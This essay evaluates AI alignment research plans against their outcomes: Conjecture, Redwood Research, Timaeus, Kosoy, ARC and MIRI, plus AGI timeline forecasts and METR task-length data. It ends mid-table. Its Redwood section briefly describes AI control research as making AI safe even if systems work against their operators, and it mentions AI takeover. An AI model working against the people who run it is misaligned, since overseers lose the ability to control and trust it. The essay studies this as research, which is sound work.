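The table leaves out nearly everything Kosoy and ARC have worked on, because most of it never had a forecast attached. A list of open problems is a better record of that work, since anyone can check the answer to a precise problem. One of Kosoy's conjectures was settled more clearly than any forecast in Wentworth's or Byrnes's updates could have been. In 2023 Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour almost completely determines its goals. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader asked what happens if you slightly change the value of a strange Go position that a good player would never reach. The best strategy stays the same, so the behaviour can't reveal the change. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false", though a different version might be true.

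But a list of problems doesn't show whether the work is fast enough. Five partly solved problems after seven or eight years would be consistent with finishing in 2035 or in 2080. Kosoy expected progress to speed up if more researchers joined, so predicting a finish date from her present pace would also require a hiring forecast, which she hasn't made.

ARC's more recent reports come closer to combining clear standards of success with odds. Its test problems have such standards, and Christiano has given odds for the final goal, but the reports give no odds for the steps between, such as a full solution for the small network with one trained layer. A forecast of a 40% chance of solving that problem by a given date would reveal more about ARC's foresight than a forecast of a 10% chance of nearly solving alignment, and readers could score it without waiting for superhuman AI.

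## Early plans of three small organizations: Conjecture, Redwood Research and Timaeus

A theorist like Wentworth or Kosoy may work for years before finding out whether an idea is useful. Conjecture, Redwood Research and Timaeus are younger organizations that rely more on experiments with neural networks, so they could expect some answers within months. Each has a public plan from 2022 or 2023 and at least one later account of how things went.

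### Conjecture's first eight months

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in March 2022 as a company that would sell products and do alignment research. In its launch statement, Conjecture (2022) named three research directions. The first was the idea that a language model is best understood as a simulator, which can play many characters without being an agent with its own goals. The second was interpretability that would still work on models with many billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The third was the history and philosophy of alignment, including ideas that researchers had abandoned too soon. Conjecture also planned an incubator for people who wanted to start their own research directions.

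That November, Conjecture reviewed its projects one by one and judged that most of its efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem" (Leahy, Black et al., 2022).

The interpretability team had looked for a better unit of analysis than the neuron. Many networks divide the space of their possible internal states into flat-sided regions, called polytopes, and compute a linear function within each. The team found less polysemanticity (one unit responding to several unrelated things) in polytopes than in neurons. But nobody could say how to use this finding, and the team had spent too long polishing the paper.

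The main post on simulators took months and was popular, but researchers who already had strong intuitions about language models didn't find it helpful. The incubator, Refine, was supposed to generate radically different research agendas, but its five participants mostly got a better grounding in the field. Conjecture decided not to run it again.

Some of the misjudgments were about fundraising. Conjecture had argued at its launch that a company with products could choose investors who supported its mission. It then prioritized the field's usual donors, and courting them took far more of its senior staff's time than expected. Worse, it spent a few months shaping its research so that donors would understand it, which slowed the research. It later wished it had built products earlier and raised more from venture capitalists. One of the backers it had named in April was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose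 cryptocurrency exchange collapsed that November.

Like MIRI, Conjecture kept its research private by default. It published its secrecy policy partly to encourage other organizations to adopt one, but none had publicly done so by the time of the retrospective.

Conjecture graded itself much more harshly than most authors do. It was looking for results that obviously work, and by that standard MIRI's logical induction would probably have failed too. Ben Pace, commenting on the retrospective, appreciated that it distinguished between producing things the company liked and making progress on alignment. A bare list of Conjecture's activities would have made the year look quite productive.

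### Cognitive emulation and the end of the company

Conjecture promised to work in shorter cycles, publish rougher work, and post several interpretability results in the next month or so. It kept the last promise, and one of the results, a test of sparse autoencoders, turned out to be important. These are small networks that learn to represent a larger network's activity using only a few items at a time from a long list, ideally with one meaning per item. By early 2025 the method was so common that Timaeus listed it among the traditional approaches to interpretability. Conjecture's launch statement also included the idea of getting a language model to label neurons. OpenAI did this in 2023, using GPT-4 to write explanations of the neurons in GPT-2.

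Conjecture predicted fairly well where interpretability would go. But by February 2023 it had announced a new main direction, cognitive emulation, and was moving away from interpretability. It had just reported that the team had learned more in two months than in the previous six. In hindsight, Conjecture seems to have given up a lot by leaving at that point, although sparse autoencoders haven't solved alignment, which was the standard it cared about.

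Cognitive emulation means breaking a task into small steps like those of human thinking, building software around language models to do each step perfectly, and combining the steps. Each step has to be perfect because errors accumulate. If each step works 99% of the time, a task with 100 steps succeeds only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). In a report on Conjecture's first two years, Leahy (2024) wrote that most of what the company had tried hadn't worked, but that after "many months of dead ends" it had found an approach it was sure of. He expected systems that could repeat any task they had done once, any number of times, without a mistake.

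By December 2024 Conjecture was calling the approach "cognitive software" and publishing guides to making simple text games with a tool called Tactics. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence. In its 2022 retrospective the company had admitted that it was at first dismissive of coordination between AI developers, but Leahy, like MIRI's leaders, ended up concentrating on it.

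| When | Plan or forecast | Due | Verdict | Later report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Posts on language models as simulators | "Upcoming" | Met | Popular, but little help to experienced researchers |
| April 2022 | Interpretability that scales to billions of parameters | No date | Partly met | Conjecture moved on, but others scaled up sparse autoencoders |
| April 2022 | An incubator for new research directions | No date | Partly met | Five participants, but no radically different agendas |
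| November 2022 | Several interpretability results | About the end of 2022 | Met | They included the work on sparse autoencoders |
| November 2022 | An agenda joining interpretability, language models, philosophy and research tools | No date | Cannot be judged | Conjecture switched to cognitive emulation |
| February 2024 | Systems that never fail at a task they have done once | No date | Missed | No public example seems to exist, and the company is closing |

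The second verdict is debatable. Leahy listed interpretability among the things Conjecture had tried before it found cognitive emulation, which suggests a verdict of "missed". The public output suggests a better verdict, because a method that Conjecture helped to start worked when others used it on large models.

### Redwood Research

Buck Shlegeris, who helps to lead the alignment nonprofit Redwood Research, published *A freshman year during the AI midgame* (Shlegeris, 2023) on 14 April 2023, while Redwood was talking to funders. He planned as if he had four years before he would have to change what he was doing, so he decided to pace himself like a student starting a four-year degree. He had felt rushed and exhausted for much of the previous year, and thought this had made him less productive.

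He planned to spend about 70% of his effort on his main projects and 20% on learning things with no immediate use, such as how image generators work. He also planned to spend a little on preparing for the period just before AGI.

His main hope for Redwood was that it would develop alignment techniques good enough for AI companies to adopt without further help. He also hoped it might find a better way to organize alignment research that other groups could copy. A third possibility was that Redwood would become the expert on some narrow problem, and that a company would be delighted to hire it when the problem became urgent.

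The most testable part of the post lists how his work should probably change once AGI was close. He would do less speculative research on new techniques, work much more with AI companies (perhaps inside one), and spend less time inventing artificial examples of models misbehaving, because there would be frightening real ones.

About two years later, a colleague at Redwood commented under the post that Redwood was doing less speculative research and concentrating on making very straightforward strategies work. It was dealing with AI companies "substantially more" and was more interested in showing risks in fairly realistic models. Its main subject had become AI control, which is research on how to make AI systems safe to use even if they are working against the people who run them.

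Shlegeris predicted the direction of the changes well, but they happened about halfway through his four-year period. The colleague also thought that AGI was now closer, which would partly explain why Redwood changed so soon. The rest of the explanation may be that Redwood found a subject it thought more promising.

| Plan or forecast in April 2023 | Due | Verdict | Later report |
|---|---|---|---|
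| Talk to people at AI companies about his later plans | April 2024 | Cannot be judged | Redwood had much more contact with companies two years later |
| Divide his effort roughly 70/20, with the rest on later plans | April 2024 | Cannot be judged | He published no breakdown |
| Speculative research and distance from companies will end when AGI is close | About April 2027 | Partly met | Redwood changed both early |
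| Develop techniques that companies adopt unaided | About April 2027 | Not yet due | Redwood was advising companies and pitching research to them |

The last row matters most. According to the colleague, Redwood's contact with companies was mostly about policies and research ideas, and Redwood did little to help them implement anything. That fits the hope that companies would do the implementing. But Redwood still had to pitch its ideas, so the techniques weren't spreading quite as effortlessly as Shlegeris had hoped.

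Shlegeris and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt later recorded a podcast of nearly four hours for Redwood Research, partly to document some of the organization's history. Shlegeris took five months to get it edited. He says in it that AI takeover isn't that large a part of his uncertainty about how well the future will go. He is about as worried that a few people will seize power, or that humanity will keep control and waste most of its opportunities. Someone grading Redwood in 2027 may therefore have to check whether its leaders' goals have changed since 2023.

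### What the shape of the error shows

Timaeus, a nonprofit announced in October 2023, made more dated forecasts than Conjecture or Redwood Research. Its work is based on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that also interests Wentworth. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for models in which many different settings produce the same behaviour.

Every possible setting of a network's parameters can be pictured as a place on a map, where the height of the ground is the network's error (its "loss"). Training moves the network downhill. Around a trained neural network the ground is usually flat in many directions, whereas in textbook statistics the lowest point is at the bottom of a bowl, so a step in any direction increases the error. For instance, if the network doesn't use a neuron's output, changing that neuron's incoming connections has no effect on the error.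 Once the network starts to use the neuron, those connections matter and the ground gets steeper. Measuring the flatness during training can therefore sometimes show that a network is acquiring structure even when the error barely changes.

The theory measures flatness with the learning coefficient, λ, which describes how quickly the range of good settings shrinks as you lower the allowed error. Take a model with one parameter, w. If its error is w², w must be within ε^(1/2) of zero to keep the error below ε, and λ is 1/2. If its error is w⁴, w only has to be within ε^(1/4) of zero, and λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first range by a factor of 100 but the second by only 10. A flatter valley has a lower λ, and the theory treats it as simpler because you need fewer digits to write down a good setting.

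This leads to a prediction about when one solution will replace another. Given n examples, an ideal Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of roughly

nL + λ log n

where L is the average error per example. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 5, and a complicated one has L = 0.05 and λ = 20. With 1,000 examples they score about 135 and 188, so the simple one wins. With 10,000 examples they score about 1,046 and 684, and the complicated one wins. The switch comes at around 2,300 examples, and it is a phase transition, comparable to water freezing.

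One of Timaeus's experiments shows the same competition in real networks. The researchers trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to fit lines to data. With few different tasks to learn, the networks memorized them, and with many they learned a general method. With an intermediate number, they learned the general method first and then switched to memorizing. The researchers measured the complexity of memorizing and found that it grew with the number of tasks, until it outweighed the benefit of learning to memorize.

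Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, so Timaeus estimates a local version of it. The program starts from the trained network, takes many small, noisy steps that stay close to it, and records how much the error rises. A very small rise means that the error surface around the trained network is flat.

### Timaeus's milestones

In *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), the founders of Timaeus and their collaborators proposed to understand networks by watching them develop, much as biologists learn about an animal from its embryo. They planned to spend about six months running checks on known examples of phase transitions, then build new tools to show in more detail the structure forming in each transition.

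The checks went well. In February 2024, Timaeus (2024) reported that it could estimate the coefficient accurately in simple linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. Changes in the coefficient also marked the transitions in a toy model and in a language model with 3 million parameters. These results came quickly, but two of the four papers behind them were mostly or entirely finished before Timaeus launched.

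Timaeus also changed a term in the report. The proposal was about phase transitions, which suggests sudden change. The changes in the language model were consistent with phase transitions in the theory's sense, but they weren't always fast when measured in training steps. Timaeus started calling them "developmental stages" and no longer expected all structure to form in them. Timaeus explained the revision, which was a sensible response to the evidence, but the results supported a slightly weaker idea than the one it had proposed.

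The table shows how the forecasts turned out.

| When | Plan or forecast | Due | Verdict | Later report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Check the idea on known examples | About January 2024 | Met | Confirmed in small networks, with a looser idea of "transition" |
| July 2023 | Build tools that show finer detail | No date | Met | A version of λ for single parts of a network |
| February 2024 | Publish the next update | Late May 2024 | Missed | The next general report seems to be from February 2025 |
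| February 2024 | Have some idea whether automatic circuit discovery is feasible | Mid-2024 | Cannot be judged | In 2025 Timaeus still expected it to be |
| February 2024 | Outline a wider agenda | "Coming months" | Partly met | A position paper, about a year later |
| February 2024 | Analyse GPT-2 | End of 2024 | Partly met | Estimates worked on larger models, but the detailed studies used small ones |
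| February 2025 | Finish a study of "susceptibilities" | About April 2025 | Met | Published on 25 April |
| February 2025 | Finish a project on stolen model weights | April 2025 | Missed | A related paper came out in October |
| February 2025 | Finish a project on memorization in AI tests | April 2025 | Cannot be judged | No public result seems to exist |
| February 2025 | Publish foundational theory papers | "Next few months" | Partly met | A paper on programs in April |
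| February 2025 | New techniques for circuit discovery | End of 2025 | Partly met | Susceptibilities separated groups of components in a small model |
| February 2025 | Reach tens of billions of parameters | End of 2025 | Cannot be judged | Models released in 2026 include ones with 1 billion or fewer |
| February 2025 | Show safety improvements in frontier models | February 2026 | Cannot be judged | No public demonstration seems to exist |

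A circuit is a group of connected parts of a network that together do one job, such as matching brackets. The finer tools in the second row come closest to finding circuits. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) measured λ for individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. They saw some heads specialize in computer code and others in ordinary language during training.

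The GPT-2 verdict could reasonably be "met". Timaeus (2025) reported complexity estimates for models with billions of parameters, more than the largest GPT-2 has. Timaeus had feared that bigger models would need an impractical number of measurements, but found that a few hundred were often enough. However, you can't tell what a model has learned from an estimate of its complexity, and the published studies that linked the coefficient to particular structures used much smaller networks.

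Susceptibilities measure how a part of a network responds to a slight change in the training data, such as a little more legal text. *Developmental Interpretability*, a website that collects the field's papers, dates the study to April 2025, as planned. It also lists *Programs as Singularities* for that month. That paper covers one of the kinds of learning machine for which Timaeus had promised exact results.

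Timaeus partnered with the UK's AI Security Institute on the projects about stolen weights and about tests. Thieves can copy a model faster if they can compress it, so Timaeus wanted to know how far compression can go. Shallow Review's survey of the field, in its entry *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, lists a paper by Timaeus researchers that connects compression to the learning coefficient. Timaeus may have given its partner an answer earlier in private, in which case the word "missed" is unfair.

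### Money, people and direction

Timaeus began with four people and $145,000. In early 2024 it had enough money to last until October, paid well below the field's usual rates, and said it most lacked senior researchers. A year later it had eight people and around $2.5 million for 2025, about 17 times its first budget. Larger experiments need more computing power, so its success with them depended partly on raising money. Its forecasts didn't cover what would happen if the money didn't arrive.

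Timaeus's plans grew as its budget did. Its 2024 goals were mostly to test whether the method worked. Its 2025 goals ranged from pure theory to the safety of the most capable models, with two projects and a follow-up study due around April, and its record for that year is patchier. Timaeus was still releasing models in July 2026. Daniel Murfet, whose Melbourne group did much of the research with Timaeus, has since helped to launch another organization, Resolution. In its launch post, which Murfet includes in his list of publications, Resolution warns that alignment is not on track.

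Conjecture started with well-known investors and more staff than Timaeus, but its search for further funds changed what its researchers worked on. Timaeus had less money and kept to one theory throughout, so each year's results were at least relevant to the previous year's forecasts. Conjecture and Redwood changed direction, which left several of their early plans with no results to compare them to.

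### Experimental and theoretical goals

Timaeus did better on its experimental goals than on its theoretical ones. Of the five experimental goals that anyone can judge (the first checks, the finer tools, GPT-2, susceptibilities and circuits), it met three and partly met two. Of two largely theoretical goals, the foundational papers and the limits of compression, it partly met one and missed the other. Two theoretical goals are too few to prove much, but the difference fits Wentworth's missed forecast for core theory.

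There are good reasons to expect this. A researcher can test a measure on a small network in weeks and drop it if it fails, but may be stuck on one step of a proof for a year. Experimenters can also save a forecast by changing the scale or loosening a definition, as with "developmental stages", while a forecast that a theorem will be proved is harder to save if the theorem is false.

The gap between measuring networks and making them safer looks larger than the gap between experiment and theory. Timaeus met its goals for detecting structure but has not clearly met any of its safety goals. In 2024 it wrote that its basic science should be judged by its contribution to alignment. By the standard Conjecture applied to itself in 2022, that contribution would so far be close to zero. If Conjecture had graded itself as Timaeus did, by whether its methods revealed something new about networks, polytopes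 would have counted as a modest success and sparse autoencoders as a large one.

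## The AGI timelines the plans assumed

A research plan can go well and still be too slow if somebody builds AGI before the work is done. Most authors said at least roughly when they expected AGI. The table gives their estimates, the date each one implies and a verdict as of 5 December 2026.

| Who and when | Estimate | Date it implies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2017 | Medium-to-high probability of no AGI by 2035, but moderately more weight on earlier dates than before | 2035 | Not yet due |
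| Wentworth, 2021 | Median of 10–15 years | 2031–2036 | Not yet due |
| Wentworth, 2022 | 20–30% on about 5 years | About the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Shlegeris, 2023 | Plan for 4 years before his work should change substantially, then 3 more before AI transforms the world | April 2027 and April 2030 | Not yet due |
| Wentworth, 2024 (long case) | About 10 years | About 2034 | Not yet due |
| Wentworth, 2024 (long case) | An AI winter is likely "in the next year or so" | About early 2026 | Cannot be judged |
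| Wentworth, 2024 (short case) | 2–3 years until AI can improve itself | December 2026 to December 2027 | Not yet due |
| Byrnes, 2024 and 2025 | Language models will probably plateau before AGI | When AGI arrives | Not yet due |
| Byrnes, 2025 | The plateau will come "any day now" | None | Cannot be judged |

MIRI's estimate combined the views of researchers who disagreed. MIRI had moved it earlier partly because of AlphaGo. In a few months, this Go program had gone from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the best. It had needed no great conceptual advance, so MIRI now expected that other fields would need fewer breakthroughs too.

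Wentworth called his 2021 median a gut estimate. A year later he had a more specific model, in which deep learning needed one more invention comparable to the 2017 transformer to reach human-level AI. The transformer had arrived about five years after the previous big step, and another five years had passed, so he was nervous that the next one was imminent. If a couple more years went by without it, he would expect AGI much later. His long case in 2024 implied AGI in about 2034, within the range he gave in 2021.

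Shlegeris planned around a four-year timeline, which he said was shorter than his median estimate. Byrnes gave no number of years.

### AI progress to December 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. (This is a task length, and has nothing to do with how long a researcher expects a project to take.)

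The best models managed tasks of about an hour in March 2025 and about five hours at the start of 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours in November, on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Growth has also sped up. Task length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for the first part of 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues now estimate about 3.6 months. That would raise yearly growth in task length from a little over threefold to about tenfold.

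Ajeya Cotra, who studies these trends for a living, guessed in January 2026 that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. The November figure is close to her original guess, but the comparison is loose because the tasks changed.

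AI also does a growing share of the research at AI companies. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its second *Research acceleration* post (2026), published in November, estimated that agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

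METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports outside evaluators' findings on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

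That estimate changed some minds quickly. Lifland and Kokotajlo had found that AI progress in 2025 was slower than their scenario predicted, but they and their co-authors now expect that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean a system that a company would rather keep than the world's best human researchers.

Eleven days later, Naam (2026) argued nearly the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He looked at the tasks that OpenAI and Google staff actually give to AI, and asked how long a task can be for the AI to still succeed 80% of the time. An extrapolation from METR's measurements gives 26.7 hours for the best model at the start of September. Naam says this is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's data, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

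Some of this gap probably comes from differences in what counts as a task. METR's main measure uses tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while real requests may be vague or impossible. But vague requests are a large part of research, so Naam's figures are a good reason not to read "27 hours" as "can replace a researcher for three days".

The measure has statistical problems too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler, calculated that errors in the human times could move the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, which is what matters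 for judging a plateau, changed by at most 10% in any version of the analysis.

### No plateau so far

Byrnes wrote in December 2025 that language models "haven't plateaued yet. But any day now, right?" He was half joking, and noted that he had copied most of the passage from the year before. If read as a forecast for 2026, it was wrong.

His serious claim is that the training methods behind language models will stop improving before they produce AGI by his demanding definition. He expects "ever-more-amazing tools" before then, so neither better tools nor an automated research intern refutes his claim.

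They are still some evidence against him. If task length follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve towards a ceiling, its percentage growth rate is proportional to the fraction of the ceiling that remains, so at half the ceiling growth would have slowed to half its original rate. Growth has instead sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. If there is a ceiling on this kind of task, it is probably well above the present level, or something has recently raised it.

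The ceiling might be lower for other abilities. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, so Byrnes could reasonably expect a plateau to appear first in tasks like these. He would need to name a measure and a date before anyone could check that prediction.

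### A winter that did not come

In *The Plan − 2024 Update*, Wentworth predicted an AI winter, a period when AI disappoints people and they stop funding it, but only if the excitement about OpenAI's o1 and o3 was overblown. These were early "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. His median guess was that the models would not lead to AI that could improve itself without human help, and that the excitement was "very overblown", though he said he wasn't very confident.

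There was no AI winter in 2025 or 2026. Anthropic had a very successful stock market debut this autumn, and Epoch AI attributes the recent acceleration to reasoning models, which Wentworth had doubted. His forecast was conditional, so it didn't fail just because no winter came, but the absence of one should have changed how likely he thinks the condition is.

He gave no probabilities, but suppose, for example, that he saw a 60% chance that the excitement was overblown, a 60% chance of a winter if it was, and a 5% chance of one if it wasn't. The chance of seeing no winter would then be 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.62. The overblown case contributes 0.24 of this, so after a year or so without a winter, the chance that the excitement was overblown would drop from 60% to 0.24/0.62, or about 39%.

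His short case has a year left. AI that improves itself without human help has not arrived. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, and over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully in the six months to July needed at least one human intervention. Both cases could also be wrong, because AI could keep improving quickly for years while people still direct the research and investors are still willing to fund it.

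Shlegeris's four-year planning figure is holding up better than the longer median he didn't use. He expected his work to change once AI companies saw themselves as building models that would soon transform the world. OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher by March 2028, published seven months before his four years ended, sounds a lot like that.

### How the timelines entered the plans

In 2017 MIRI said its shorter AGI timeline had led it to put more weight on its relationships with groups like OpenAI and DeepMind, because fewer important new groups would have time to appear. It said it had also changed its research priorities, because some lines of work would no longer produce results in time and an early AGI was more likely to resemble the machine learning of the day.

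The second effect is hard to reconcile with MIRI's largest project of those years, a search for a replacement for gradient descent. If AGI came soon, companies would probably build it with gradient descent before a substitute was ready. MIRI could answer that it thought such an AGI would be too opaque to align in practice, so there was much hope only if AGI came late enough for a substitute to be ready. But then the project needed to move fast, and by 2020 time pressure was one of MIRI's reasons for stopping it.

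In 2021 John Wentworth wrote that he wouldn't change strategy much until AGI was about 18 to 24 months away. Until then he expected to gain more by reducing his confusion than by doing anything else. He compared this to building the tallest possible tower by a deadline. People got from castles to skyscrapers by learning about materials and structures, so he would study those until the deadline was close and then build with whatever he understood. He thought this last step would take less than 12 months, and allowed up to twice that because projects usually run late.

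To follow the rule, he has to know when AGI is 24 months away. In his short case, self-improving AI arrives by the end of 2027, so he should have switched by June 2026. In his long case, he has until about 2032. He thought the long case was more likely, but he didn't say how likely the short case would have to be for him to switch.

It should probably be well under 50%. If he spends two years on the emergency plan and AGI is ten years off, he loses at most a fifth of his time, and less if he learns something he needed anyway from trying the theory on real networks. If he carries on as usual and AGI is two years off, he will have nothing ready to use.

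The rule also assumed that his tools were nearly finished. His emergency plan in 2021 was to spend a few months improving the efficiency of his algorithms for extracting abstractions, then apply them to interpretability. He has still not reported a working version, so 24 months may no longer be enough.

By 2024 he had a different view of what would happen if AGI came soon. He thought any good outcome would probably require handing much of alignment research over to AI, and that the main bottleneck would then be people's understanding of how to align something much smarter than they are. That gives him a reason to keep working on theory even if AGI is close. But the handover depends on AI being good at alignment research, and METR's results on test design and philosophy are discouraging for the parts that need judgment.

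### Eight years of research under three timelines

Wentworth privately estimated that his whole plan would take about eight years. The table shows how an eight-year project that starts today would do if AGI were 15, 10 or 3 years away. The last column assumes the researcher reserves the final two years for an emergency effort, as Wentworth's rule suggests.

| Time until AGI | The project takes 8 years | The project takes 12 years | Ordinary research before the last two years |
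|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | Finished with 7 years to spare | Finished with 3 years to spare | 13 years, more than enough |
| 10 years | Finished with 2 years to spare | 2 years short | 8 years, exactly enough |
| 3 years | Three eighths done | A quarter done | 1 year, an eighth done |

If AGI arrives in 15 years, the project can take nearly twice as long as planned and still be useful. If AGI arrives in 10 years, a delay of just over two years would make the project too late, and research projects often take more than a quarter longer than planned. The difference between 10 and 15 years therefore matters a lot to a researcher whose median is in that range.

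If AGI arrived three years into Wentworth's eight-year plan, the value of his work would depend on whether partial progress is useful, as it is in a vaccination campaign but not in building a bridge. Wentworth expected partial understanding to be useful, but he planned to do more of the theory early and most of the application later. After three years he might have most of the theory and hardly any evidence that it works on a real network.

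AI could also speed up the research. Doubling the pace would cut the eight years to four, which is still too long; finishing in three would require working about 2.7 times as fast. METR estimates a speedup of about twofold at Anthropic, which has huge amounts of computing power and many tasks that a computer can check. A pair of theorists might gain more than that on proofs and much less on deciding what to prove.

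### Planning for a less likely world

A researcher can reasonably plan for a future that isn't the most likely one if it is likely enough and her work would help enough in it. Byrnes makes this argument for his own plan. Nobody knows yet what kind of algorithm the first AGI will use, so he thinks different researchers should prepare for different kinds, and far fewer people are preparing for brain-like AGI than for AGI based on language models.

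Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance AGI will come from language models and a 20% chance it will be brain-like, and that 1,000 people work on the safety of the first kind and 10 on the second. Suppose also that every doubling of the workforce helps equally, so one more person in a group of n adds about 1/n. Weighted by these chances, an extra person adds 0.8/1,000 = 0.0008 in the first group and 0.2/10 = 0.02 in the second, which is 25 times as much. Even if Byrnes were quite wrong about the plateau, his choice would remain the better one unless the chance of brain-like AGI fell below about 1%.

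The argument makes almost any neglected idea look good, because it divides by the number of people working on it. Some problems have few researchers because nobody can make progress on them. Byrnes's plan also requires the developers of a brain-like AGI to notice in time that their reward function is dangerous, look for a better one in the published research, and find one there that works. If the first two steps together have a 50% chance and the last has 20%, the 25-fold advantage shrinks to 2.5-fold, although research on language models needs a similar discount for its own uncertain steps.

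If language models become AGI first, brain-like AGI may never matter, or AI systems may invent it themselves and study its safety with far more researchers than Byrnes could recruit.

The same reasoning supports Wentworth's plan. An eight-year plan can only succeed if AGI is at least eight years away, so he can plan for that case even if he comes to think three years is more likely, as long as he has little to offer in the shorter case. Shlegeris, by contrast, planned for less time than he expected to have. A field with many researchers can cover both cases by dividing the work, but Wentworth and Lorell are only two people, and working on an emergency plan would leave them less time for the theory.

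## How outside reviewers judged the same work

Most of the grades so far came from people who already believed in the research. Outside reviewers, several of whom spent considerable time on the task, also judged MIRI's and Wentworth's work and generally rated it lower. For MIRI, the gap was widest on the work that had received its top grade.

### Open Philanthropy reads MIRI's papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It found MIRI's work unusually hard to assess, so it organized a review of five recent results that MIRI considered noteworthy. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided the four written papers among themselves, with two reading each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. The fifth result,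 logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and programme officer Daniel Dewey reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" and, less confidently, that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. They compared all the output they had reviewed to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

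Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway. It doubted its own judgment because MIRI had worked on these problems for years when hardly anyone else did. It also credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early and thought the money might bring more researchers into the field. Part of the grant was to thank MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. So the size of the grant is a poor guide to what the reviewers thought of the research.

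### The papers behind the first top grade

MIRI gave itself 5 out of 5 for logical uncertainty in 2015, mainly for its separate methods for logical relations and statistical patterns. Papers on both were among those under review.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes several harsh comments on the papers. One reviewer noted that the first method's running time grows double-exponentially. If a problem of size 5 takes 2³² steps, or about 4 billion, a problem of size 6 takes 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. The reviewer also suspected that nobody could work out how close the method's current answer was to its final one. Another reviewer wanted to see a natural example where the method gave sensible probabilities and older methods didn't.

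The second paper did worse. One reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two". Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. This reviewer also pointed out several errors in MIRI's proof. The two disagreed widely about how hard the paper was, so outside grades can be noisy too.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, agreed with much of this. He didn't find either paper particularly compelling on its own. He was interested in the two together, because trying to combine them had led to logical induction, and he had thought of them as a single result. He counted a very slow algorithm as progress, because the existing theories of ideal reasoning can't run on any computer. He admitted that the proof was "a bit lax",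 and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

A paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar impressed the reviewers most. It shows how a system can check proofs about a successor that checks proofs about its own successor, and so on to any chosen depth. The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. The paper belongs to Vingean reflection, an area MIRI gave only a 3 for 2015, so the reviewers ranked the two areas in the opposite order from MIRI. One adviser called the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but considered it less promising than most safety research. That adviser expected future AI systems to rely on rules of thumb rather than formal proofs.

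### Soares's predictions of the reviews

Before the papers went out, Open Philanthropy asked Soares how he thought the reviewers would react. The table gives his probabilities for the outside reviewers' reactions and summarizes what they wrote.

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | What the reviewers wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
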